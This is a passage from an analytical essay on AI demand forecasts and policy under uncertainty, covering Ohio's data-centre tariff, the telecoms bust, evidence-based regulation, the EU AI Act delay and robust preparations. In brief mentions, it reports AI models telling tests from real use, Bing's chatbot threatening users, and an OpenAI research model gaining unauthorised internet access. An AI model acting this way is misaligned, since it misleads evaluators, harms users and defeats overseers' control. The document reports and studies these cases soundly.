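Regulators usually let a utility charge its customers for the cost of its lines, plus a profit. Suppose a utility builds lines that cost $200 million a year for a group of data centres. If the data centres use only half the power they asked for and pay only for what they use, households and other businesses pay the other $100 million. Customers may pay more even if the data centres never open. PJM's auctions set the price that power plants will receive for being available in a later year. An inflated forecast of demand can raise that price, which customers later pay. Ohio manufacturers say that inflated forecasts are already affecting ordinary bills, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

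### Contracts that move the risk

A *minimum payment* makes a customer pay for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use the power. With a minimum of 85%, the data centres in the example would pay $170 million a year and other customers $30 million. *Collateral*, such as a deposit or a guarantee, protects the utility if the customer goes bankrupt. An *exit fee* is a charge for ending the contract early.

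These terms also affect who applies. Suppose a project would earn its developer $300 million if it succeeded, while its failure would leave $200 million of useless power lines. If the developer itself loses *K* million dollars when the project fails, applying pays on average when the chance of success is above

*K* / (*K* + 300)

| What the developer loses if the project fails | Chance of success that makes applying worthwhile |
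|---|---|
| A study fee of $100,000 | 0.03% |
| $20 million, because it owns nothing more | 6% |
| Collateral of $100 million | 25% |
| The whole $200 million | 40% |

When an application costs only $100,000, a developer can sensibly submit one for a project with a one in a thousand chance of going ahead. If the developer has to cover the whole cost of failure, it will sign only if it thinks the project has at least a 40% chance. A signature is therefore much better evidence of what the developer expects than an application is.

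### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because it had run out of capacity to bring power into the area. In May 2024 it proposed a separate tariff for data centres, a set of prices and conditions that the state regulator has to approve. In July 2025 the regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, adopted a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the commission's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart (PUCO, 2025). It rejected a rival settlement backed by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group.

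AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the terms. The earlier minimum of 65% comes from a summary by the law firm Vorys.

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | New data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more |
| Application | Control of a site and a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity (previously 65%) |
| Build-up period | Up to four years, starting at half of reserved capacity |
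| Length of contract | The build-up period plus eight years |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum payments over the contract, unless the customer has a high credit rating and ample cash |
| Cancellation before service starts, or a delay of over a year | The customer repays the full cost of building its connection |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum payments, available only after the fifth year following the build-up |
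| Transfer | The customer may pass up to 25% of its capacity to another data centre on the same terms |

A customer that leaves early gets no discount on its minimum payments. A contract with a four-year build-up lasts 12 years, and the customer can't leave until nine have passed. The exit fee then equals the minimum payments for the remaining three years. A solvent customer therefore owes the minimum payments for all 12 years unless it finds another data centre to take some of its capacity.

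Requests fell sharply as applicants had to commit more, according to figures in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| Stage | What applicants had to do | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Original queue | Ask | Over 30 GW |
| September 2025 | Control a site and pay the study fee | 13.0 GW |
| February 2026 | Sign the contract | 5.6 GW |

More than half of the queue dropped out at a stage that cost at most $100,000 per project, which is tiny compared with the price of a large data centre. In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), an AEP Ohio director says the rules separate real projects from "tire kickers". But developers may also have left for other reasons. They had read the full terms before they paid for a study, so the 12-year contract may have deterred some of them. Before they had to sign, they also learned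 that no power would be available until about the end of 2031, which would have driven away a developer who wanted to open in 2028 even if the contract had been free.

The fall from 30 GW also exaggerates how far the tariff corrected the forecast. Ryan Augsburger, the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, said AEP had never used the 30 GW figure as a planning forecast, according to The Marietta Times. It is fairer to compare the 11.1 GW forecast that AEP gave PJM with 4.8 GW, which is 85% of the demand that developers later signed for. Even on that measure, the forecast was more than twice as high as the contracts justified.

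Utilities can also overstate demand. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (March 2026) reported that the commission's staff had found AEP Ohio's forecasts significantly overstated, partly because the utility had counted some data centre demand more than once. AEP accepted corrected numbers. The association has a reason to emphasise this because it is fighting the tariff in court, but the gap it found is real. The tariff charges developers who ask for too much power, while a utility can still profit from lines it builds because of its own high forecast.

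About two-thirds of the data centre demand under contract (12.2 GW) is exempt from the new terms for now, because developers signed for it before the tariff began. In August 2026 PUCO (2026) closed another route for costs to reach households. A data centre that leaves its own energy supplier and returns to the utility's default service must now give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the energy bought for it.

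The queue is growing again. In October AEP reported 84 GW of contracts with large customers across all its states, 22% more than before, mainly because of one 10.4 GW project in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project is nearly twice as large as all the demand that developers had signed for under the tariff by February. It includes about 10.2 GW of gas-fired generation (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). A developer that builds its own power plant takes the risk that the plant will stand idle, but this developer still depends on high-voltage lines that AEP Ohio will build.

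### Do strict terms stop useful projects?

Technology companies wanted shorter contracts and a more flexible build-up. The manufacturers' association appealed against the decision. In a press release quoted by Mahoning Matters, it warned of a precedent that could be used to "weaken Ohio's economic edge". It also objected that a utility could single out other industries next. The state's consumer advocate defended the tariff before the Ohio Supreme Court in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

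The economic objection can be correct. Suppose the project in the earlier example would also bring $200 million of benefits to other people, such as local builders and users of the AI, if it succeeded. Counting everyone's gains and losses, it would be worth building if its chance of success were above 200/700, or 29%. A developer who has to cover the whole $200 million loss but receives none of the wider benefit will still refuse anything below 40%. The strict terms would therefore block worthwhile projects with chances between 29% and 40%, and nobody can count these projects because developers never build them.

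In Ohio, though, the alternative to the tariff was a ban on new connections in the busiest area. The tariff let AEP Ohio lift that ban, and without it some projects that signed might still be waiting. A better argument for looser terms is that developers can move to a state that offers them, but fewer states now do. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, proposed contracts of at least 14 years with an exit fee, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Virginia's regulator approved a version in November 2025 that takes effect in January 2027. Large customers there will have to pay for at least 85% of the line capacity they reserve but only 60% of the generating capacity, so other customers could still pay for part of an idle power plant.

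### What the telecoms boom left behind

Investors have funded infrastructure because of a technology forecast before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. An American government report repeated the figure in 1998. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold if it doubled every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubled every year. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fibre, so the networks needed fewer fibres.

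Federal Communications Commission chairman Michael Powell told the Senate in July 2002 that the telecoms industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value in two years. WorldCom, whose subsidiary had spread the 100-day claim, went bankrupt that month after a huge accounting fraud. Global Crossing had gone bankrupt in January with about $12 billion of debt, and new investors bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. Equipment makers also lost money they had lent customers to buy their equipment. Some technology companies now take a similar risk by promising to pay if financially weaker customers can't, according to the Advisor Perspectives column.

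Over the next decade, much of the fibre carried streaming video and cloud computing, and companies such as Google bought unused lines cheaply. But most of the people who gained had not paid to build it, and a telecoms investor who correctly foresaw the internet of 2010 could still have lost everything in 2002.

An AI bust would leave less behind for each dollar spent than the telecoms bust did. Optical fibre lasts for decades, but technology companies expect to replace AI servers after about five or six years. If demand arrived ten years late, the buildings and power connections might still be useful, but the chips would be obsolete. The losses could also fall on electricity customers, who can't choose another company to run their power lines, whereas telecoms investors had chosen to buy the shares and bonds.

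### When the forecaster can't pay

Other organisations can borrow the idea behind AEP Ohio's tariff. If a supplier says that AI will handle all the insurer's claims by 2029, the insurer can offer to pay for each claim the system settles correctly, rather than sign a fixed ten-year contract. A supplier that refuses may doubt its own forecast, though it may also be too small to carry the risk. Alphabet has taken on some risk of this kind in the power industry. At the end of 2025 it was guaranteeing up to $5.7 billion so that its future power suppliers could order equipment with long delivery times, according to its filing *Commitments and Contingencies*.

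Still, a company's willingness to pay is only partial evidence of what it believes. Demand for ordinary AI products or fear of a rival could explain Alphabet's commitments just as well as a belief in superhuman AI.

The method works badly when the forecaster has little to lose. A developer with $20 million can promise to cover a $200 million loss, but it would go bankrupt before paying in full, so in the earlier example it gains from applying even at a 6% chance of success. Requiring collateral reduces this problem, but a small company with a sound project may be unable to raise the money, and rich companies don't have to post any even if their projects are doubtful. EPRI quotes the Ohio commission's finding that data centres carry risks common to their whole industry. If AI demand collapsed, many customers could fail in the same year, when a utility would find it hardest to replace them.

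Even a signed promise to pay may be unenforceable. In the 1970s, public utilities in the north-western United States expected electricity demand to double every ten years and set out to build five nuclear plants. Eighty-eight utilities promised to pay for two of the plants whether or not they were finished. Demand grew much more slowly than expected, and the builders abandoned both. In 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's local utilities had lacked the power to make that promise, and the builders defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

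Some losses are too large for any contract to cover. Tan's proposal to make whoever is first to deploy AGI pay for a disaster had the same weakness. Liability does little to restrain a developer when the damage would exceed everything it owns, so a government that wants to limit such a risk has to act before the harm occurs.

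## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

A government that limits a risk before any harm occurs has to act without proof that the harm was coming. More than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which calls this the *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

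The review itself shows how quickly evidence ages. It came out in February 2026, used work published before December 2025, and said AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, METR's measure of the length of tasks that agents complete with an 80% success rate had reached three hours.

A government that waits for clearer test results may not get them. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make tests less informative and cause testers to miss a dangerous ability before release.

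### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

A technology becomes harder to control as people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology then resist restrictions. A regulator could therefore have excellent evidence and still be unable to act on it.

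Collingridge proposed making decisions easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, including keeping other technical options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. He also preferred many small installations to a few huge ones, because replacing a small one costs less.

Laws can have the same problem as technologies. Companies hire staff to comply with a law, consultants sell advice on it, and officials build careers enforcing it. If the law turns out to be wrong, they all have reasons to keep it.

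### The case for a high standard of evidence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes legal reactions to new technology as often "panicked, preachy, and prone to overreach". It also warns of *ossification*, where the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that an agency leaves an outdated rule in place.

The European Union's AI Act shows how early rules can be a poor fit for later technology. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, its obligations depended mainly on what an AI system was used for, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, released 19 months later, could be used for almost anything. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the law in 2024. If they had passed the original version quickly, they would have had to amend it almost immediately.

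Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $2 million for a safety assessment. That is 0.02% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million, so the large company might welcome the rule. Exempting small developers would help, but it would also exempt any that have a dangerous model.

The most serious harm from acting early may be the useful work it prevents. *Radical Optionality* describes the view that calls to regulate speculative AI risks resemble past calls to regulate nuclear energy, which arguably deprived people of cheap, clean power. It is disputed how much regulation contributed to nuclear power's decline, since the plants were also hard to build on budget. But if strict rules prevented even a modest number of plants from being built, the coal burned in their place killed people,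 and safety regulators did not have to count those deaths.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the best-known appeal for evidence-based AI policy in 2024. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote the passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and argue that such appeals can do harm.

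### How a demand for proof can delay action

Tobacco companies spent decades insisting that governments should wait for more research, and fossil fuel companies later did the same about climate change. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign before turning against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

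Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence tends to make AI look safer than it is. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could learn little from it. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and its good record had made it easier to neglect engineers' warnings.

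Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 appeal's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed. By 1964 the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that superhuman AI would escape human control. The comparison fits better where AI companies withhold evidence of harm.

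Tobacco and climate change are also cases in which the warnings proved right, but the warning about saccharin, an artificial sweetener, proved wrong. American regulators proposed banning it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people, and Congress removed the label in 2000. The mistake did little harm because Congress had chosen a label and more research over a ban.

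*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American requests for views on AI policy. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign that public comments alone let companies control the evidence regulators see. It can't rule out influence through private meetings or through evidence that companies leave out.

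Almost everyone claims to support evidence-based policy. Tran and colleagues recount that Joe Biden issued a memorandum in 2021 telling federal agencies to follow the best available science. Donald Trump withdrew it in 2025 and ordered agencies to follow "gold standard science". Two governments with opposite views on regulation could both endorse evidence-based policy because the principle doesn't specify how much evidence a particular rule needs.

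### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to make companies test, record and report sooner, because doing so helps fill the gaps in knowledge.

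They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up AI institutes, register the most advanced models, and require risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and partly met five. The United States and Britain each fully met only one, by having an AI institute.

Supporters of a high standard of evidence have asked for much the same. In 2025 the 17 people who wrote the 2024 appeal, with three others, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that policymakers set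 up reporting systems to generate evidence from the leading developers.

The cost-loss rule explains why the two sides can agree. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule costs $20 million and averts 1% of the loss, or $1 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. Banning a type of model costs $40 billion in lost benefits and averts 80% of the loss, or $80 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. It therefore makes sense to require a high standard of evidence for the ban but not for the reporting rule. The reports may also show whether the ban is needed.

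In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. He said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then took advice from a working group led by three of the people who signed the 2025 recommendations. A year after the veto, he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing staff who raise concerns.

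Process rules still have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible", which is too optimistic. They themselves quote legal advice that warns engineers against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer might find the document. Compulsory reports would force companies to write something, but the lawyers who give this advice would edit it. A regulator without technical staff might learn very little from hundreds of cautiously worded reports.

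The remaining disagreement is about dangers that nobody has observed. If the first clear evidence of a dangerous system is a catastrophe, reporting rules will not settle the question in time. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions of people will want restrictions anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful" because there is no past data. On their view, nobody can show that the risk is high enough to justify a ban. Reporting rules can narrow this dispute only if smaller failures happen before a catastrophe and the rules expose them.

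### How fast should society adopt a risky technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the dilemma mathematically. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may cause a disaster. Their illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. One of their examples is large language models in schools, which people might be unable to remove after discovering that they harmed pupils.

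Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. A sector should adopt the technology once the damage it could do, as a multiple of the sector's output, is below

*L* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*) × [(1 − 1/*Q*)/(*μλη*) − (1/*Q*)/(*ρ* − *g*₀)]

Here *Q* is the ratio of the new technology's productivity to the old one's, *g* and *g*₀ are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies, and *ρ* is the discount rate. *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is its yearly arrival rate if it is, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. As *μ* falls, *L* rises and more sectors should adopt the new technology.

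The damage multiples range evenly from one to five. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The formula then gives these results as long as no disaster occurs:

| Years | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors adopting if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
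| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Society should wait decades in both cases, and longer for the technology that grows faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits are also so large and so far in the future that a few years' delay reduces their value relatively little. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), keeps this result for technologies whose social damage would be large.

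However, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. A growth rate of 3.8% is close to the discount rate of 4%, so the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. If the discount rate is 5%, full adoption takes about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the faster one should then spread sooner. The starting chance of 20% is also rough, because Acemoglu and Lensman got it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

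Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning, or increase the risk. If people discover problems mainly through use, keeping the technology out of every sector for 20 years would teach them little.

Their argument about private firms depends less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. It may also adopt it first where the damage to others is greatest. For example, a social media company can profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. A government could let firms use AI to translate manuals while keeping it out of power grid controls.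 In the model, a suitable restriction of this kind is always better than no regulation if firms bear less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike.

### Speed limits and fixed promises

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, account for learning about a technology both from using it and as time passes. They recommend that a regulator limit how far a company can expand a technology in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company offer an AI doctor to 10,000 patients this year and, if those patients do well, to 100,000 next year.

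The company will often know more than the regulator, and it can expand more slowly than the limit allows if it has found a problem or expects to learn more soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. The regulator will also still want to follow this policy later, so it doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has expanded and can enforce the limit. It also covers only one company. If a company in another country can ignore the limit, a government may slow its own industry without preventing the disaster.

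Companies usually ask for rules that won't change. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) use the example of subsidies to study what it costs to promise such rules. A government wants a firm to spend 6 on a project that earns the firm 1 in each of two periods, so the firm needs a subsidy of 4 on average. Each unit of subsidy will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and everyone will learn which after the first period.

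| Subsidy promised | If subsidies prove cheap | If they prove expensive | Government's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Partly fixed | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Completely fixed | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The flexible promise is the cheapest, but it gives the firm a reason to wait and invest only if the subsidy turns out to be high. If the government can't reserve the subsidy for firms that invest early, it has to use the partly fixed promise, which costs 5.5. The extra certainty doesn't benefit the firm, which breaks even on average either way. A completely fixed subsidy costs 50% more than the flexible one.

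Governments face the same choice when AI companies ask for stable rules, although Choi and colleagues don't discuss AI. In 2025 the US Congress considered banning states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have encouraged companies to invest, but it would also have prevented states from responding to anything they learned before 2035. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. A government can give companies some certainty, and keep more of its ability to respond, by saying in advance how it will change its rules in response to evidence.

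### A forecast in a budget speech

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), the president of the European Commission said the Commission expected AI to "approach human reasoning" in 2026. Officials who negotiated the current EU budget had expected this around 2050.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to ask where the forecast came from. The European Commission pointed to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025). On 10 November 2025, the council published an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. The letter had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw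 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They also wanted her to seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatures.

The scientists were right about the sources, since all three men run companies that gain when governments expect rapid progress, and the Commission could easily have asked independent researchers as well. But the forecast has held up better than the scientists probably expected. Although "approach human reasoning" is too vague to grade, in September 2026 an AI system solved a mathematical problem that people had failed to solve for generations.

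The forecast probably didn't determine what von der Leyen proposed. She used it to argue that the EU, which allocates 90% of its money at the start of a seven-year period, needs a more flexible budget. She also cited floods, storms and the war in Ukraine, and her conclusion would be just as strong without the sentence about AI. A flexible budget would also give the Commission more freedom over spending, which it had reason to want regardless of what happened with AI.

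Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that such forecasts do affect spending. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI, and they object to the EU's aim of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. The data centres are a better target for criticism than the speech because they are hard to undo, but the Commission could also defend them by pointing to demand for today's AI. Shrishak and Birhane's other example, a €7 million AI tool for Commission staff, doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI.

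### The delay to the AI Act

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by academics and campaigners, urged the Commission to hold to that position. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to as late as August 2028.

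The Commission's reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. A company can't easily prove that it meets standards that haven't been written. But a firm deadline puts pressure on the people writing the standards, and companies that had prepared for 2026 lost some of the benefit of doing so.

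Politics also contributed to the delay. *Radical Optionality* quotes Mario Draghi's 2024 review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to focus on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". The Commission presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify European law. As negotiations approached in 2026, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to contain and that the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures.

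Neither a forecast nor an incident explains this decision. The forecast by the Commission's president would have been a reason to hurry. The delay left most of the rules for general-purpose models in place. Developers of the most capable models must still test and document them and report serious incidents. Both sides of the evidence dispute support obligations of this kind. A forecast of superhuman AI is a much stronger reason to protect those rules than to insist on the original date for the credit-scoring rules.

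### The American turn in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. After a summit in September, the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported.

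The new bodies can gather information, but their creation placed no limits on AI companies, so the change was smaller than it sounds. In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

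Trump announced the task force at least a month before METR's reports on faster AI research came out, so the reports can't have prompted it. Company leaders' forecasts alone don't explain why the change came that autumn, because the leaders had been making them for almost two years. The mathematical breakthrough in September may have made the forecasts more believable.

An incident at OpenAI may have contributed to Trump's decision to announce the task force. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Trump announced the task force three days after the pause ended. The timing is consistent with a link, but it doesn't show that the White House acted because of the incident, or even knew about it.

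Political motives are at least as plausible. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, and Trump's condition about China suggests he saw AI partly as a contest with that country. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force fits that view. These explanations could all be partly true, and only records of White House discussions could show which mattered most.

The talks with China have produced less than either government implied. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so neither government could cite a text if the other later denied it. The channel for reporting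 incidents is more modest but could be more useful, because the two governments can warn each other about a system that is out of control without agreeing on when superhuman AI will arrive.

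## Which preparations are worth making whatever the date, and what should trigger more?

A channel for reporting AI incidents would be useful whether superhuman AI arrived in 2028 or in 2060. The same is true of many other preparations, but some make sense only if rapid change is close. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on the date.

Sarma and colleagues call a policy robust if it is valuable whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods unlike today's. Their examples for governments are technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums where countries can coordinate. Governments bet on early arrival if they set strict safety requirements that take effect soon, and on late arrival if they wait to see what AI does to jobs before adjusting labour policy. Sarma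 and colleagues accept that officials will sometimes make such bets, but want them to state the date they are assuming and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should change it.

| Policy area | What should change the policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Proof that a system has a dangerous capability, even before its release | Attackers can use a capability before other people adopt it |
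| Research and competitiveness | Nothing: support should continue steadily | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Jobs and benefits | Measured layoffs, wages and productivity | Officials can observe these and adjust their response |

Security officials should assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because building a testing team too soon does far less harm than missing a dangerous capability. They should also ask whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps both, and which side gains more depends on whether defenders can repair the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

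The advice to fund research steadily is too broad. It suits the training of scientists, but Sarma and colleagues also apply it to computing infrastructure, and AI chips soon become obsolete. A government that fills a national computing centre with them in 2027 is implicitly betting on when it will need them.

### What a firm can do on any timeline

A firm can start with ordinary security. It can install software updates within days, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and rehearse restoring its systems from them. These habits protect it against today's criminals as well as future ones with better AI.

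An organisation can also remove duplicates from its data, correct errors and record what it may lawfully use each file for. Any AI system will need this, and so will an auditor.

Being able to change suppliers is useful even if AI stops improving, because prices can change without warning. When the programming assistant GitHub Copilot moved from flat subscriptions to charging by use, some users claimed that their projected monthly bills had jumped from $29 to nearly $750, according to a TechCrunch report cited by R&D World. Those were probably extreme cases. Still, a firm that has tried its work on a second supplier's model can switch, or at least negotiate. Firms should also keep their instructions, test cases and records in a form that other systems can read.

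Finally, a firm needs staff who can test new systems on its own work. An insurer could set aside closed claims with known correct outcomes and run every new model on them. It should keep these claims private, since Sarma and colleagues note that leading public tests often become too easy within two years and that test questions leak into training data. The set also has to be large enough to estimate the error rate precisely. If a model gets 10 of 200 claims wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. With 100 errors in 2,000 claims, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

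### What a government can build

Governments need technical staff who can question a company's test results, not just read the summary. They also need to test the most advanced systems before release, which requires secure facilities and companies' cooperation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to fund this work continuously, because one-off grants produce tests that soon go out of date. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

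In early 2026, for example, their own review listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. That assessment was out of date by September.

Benefit systems also take a long time to prepare. A government can write the rules for emergency payments, and make sure its software can process twice the usual number of claims, before it knows whether AI or an ordinary recession will cause the next wave of unemployment.

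*Resilience* means being able to absorb an attack or a failure and recover from it. A hospital is more resilient if its staff can work on paper for a week, and a water company if its engineers can run the pumps by hand. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making the models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people. They have an interest in calling resilience neglected, because they were announcing a research organisation that will work on it. But their reasoning doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives.

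None of these measures can be relied on whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin at once and put the quickest measures first. A hospital can rehearse a week of working on paper this winter, but a ministry may need more than a year to recruit and vet a team of AI specialists.

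### When a useful measure should still lose

"Robust" is an easy label to apply, because almost any sensible project does some good in every future. The money could also have gone elsewhere. Suppose an insurer has $1 million to spend and three ways to spend it, with these returns:

| Project | Return if AI changes its market slowly | Return if AI changes it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and recovery drills | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |
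| Repairing old data | $1.3 million | $2.0 million |
| A better claims website | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |

Repairing the data earns more than it costs in both futures. But if the backups are already in place, the choice is between repairing the data and building the website, and the data repair is better only if the chance of rapid change is above 20%. An insurer that puts the chance at 12% should build the website. The backups are the only preparation worth making whatever the date, because no alternative beats them in either future.

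Anthropic ran into this problem with its own security, according to the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy. The old policy led staff to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying the company's models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. For each goal in the new plan, staff asked in what circumstances they might wish they had spent the effort on something else. Any board could ask the same question before it calls a measure robust.

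### How to write a trigger

Larger preparations can wait for a trigger. Each trigger needs an indicator that someone measures, the level that prompts action, a person responsible for checking it, an action that is ready to start, and a date for reviewing the trigger itself.

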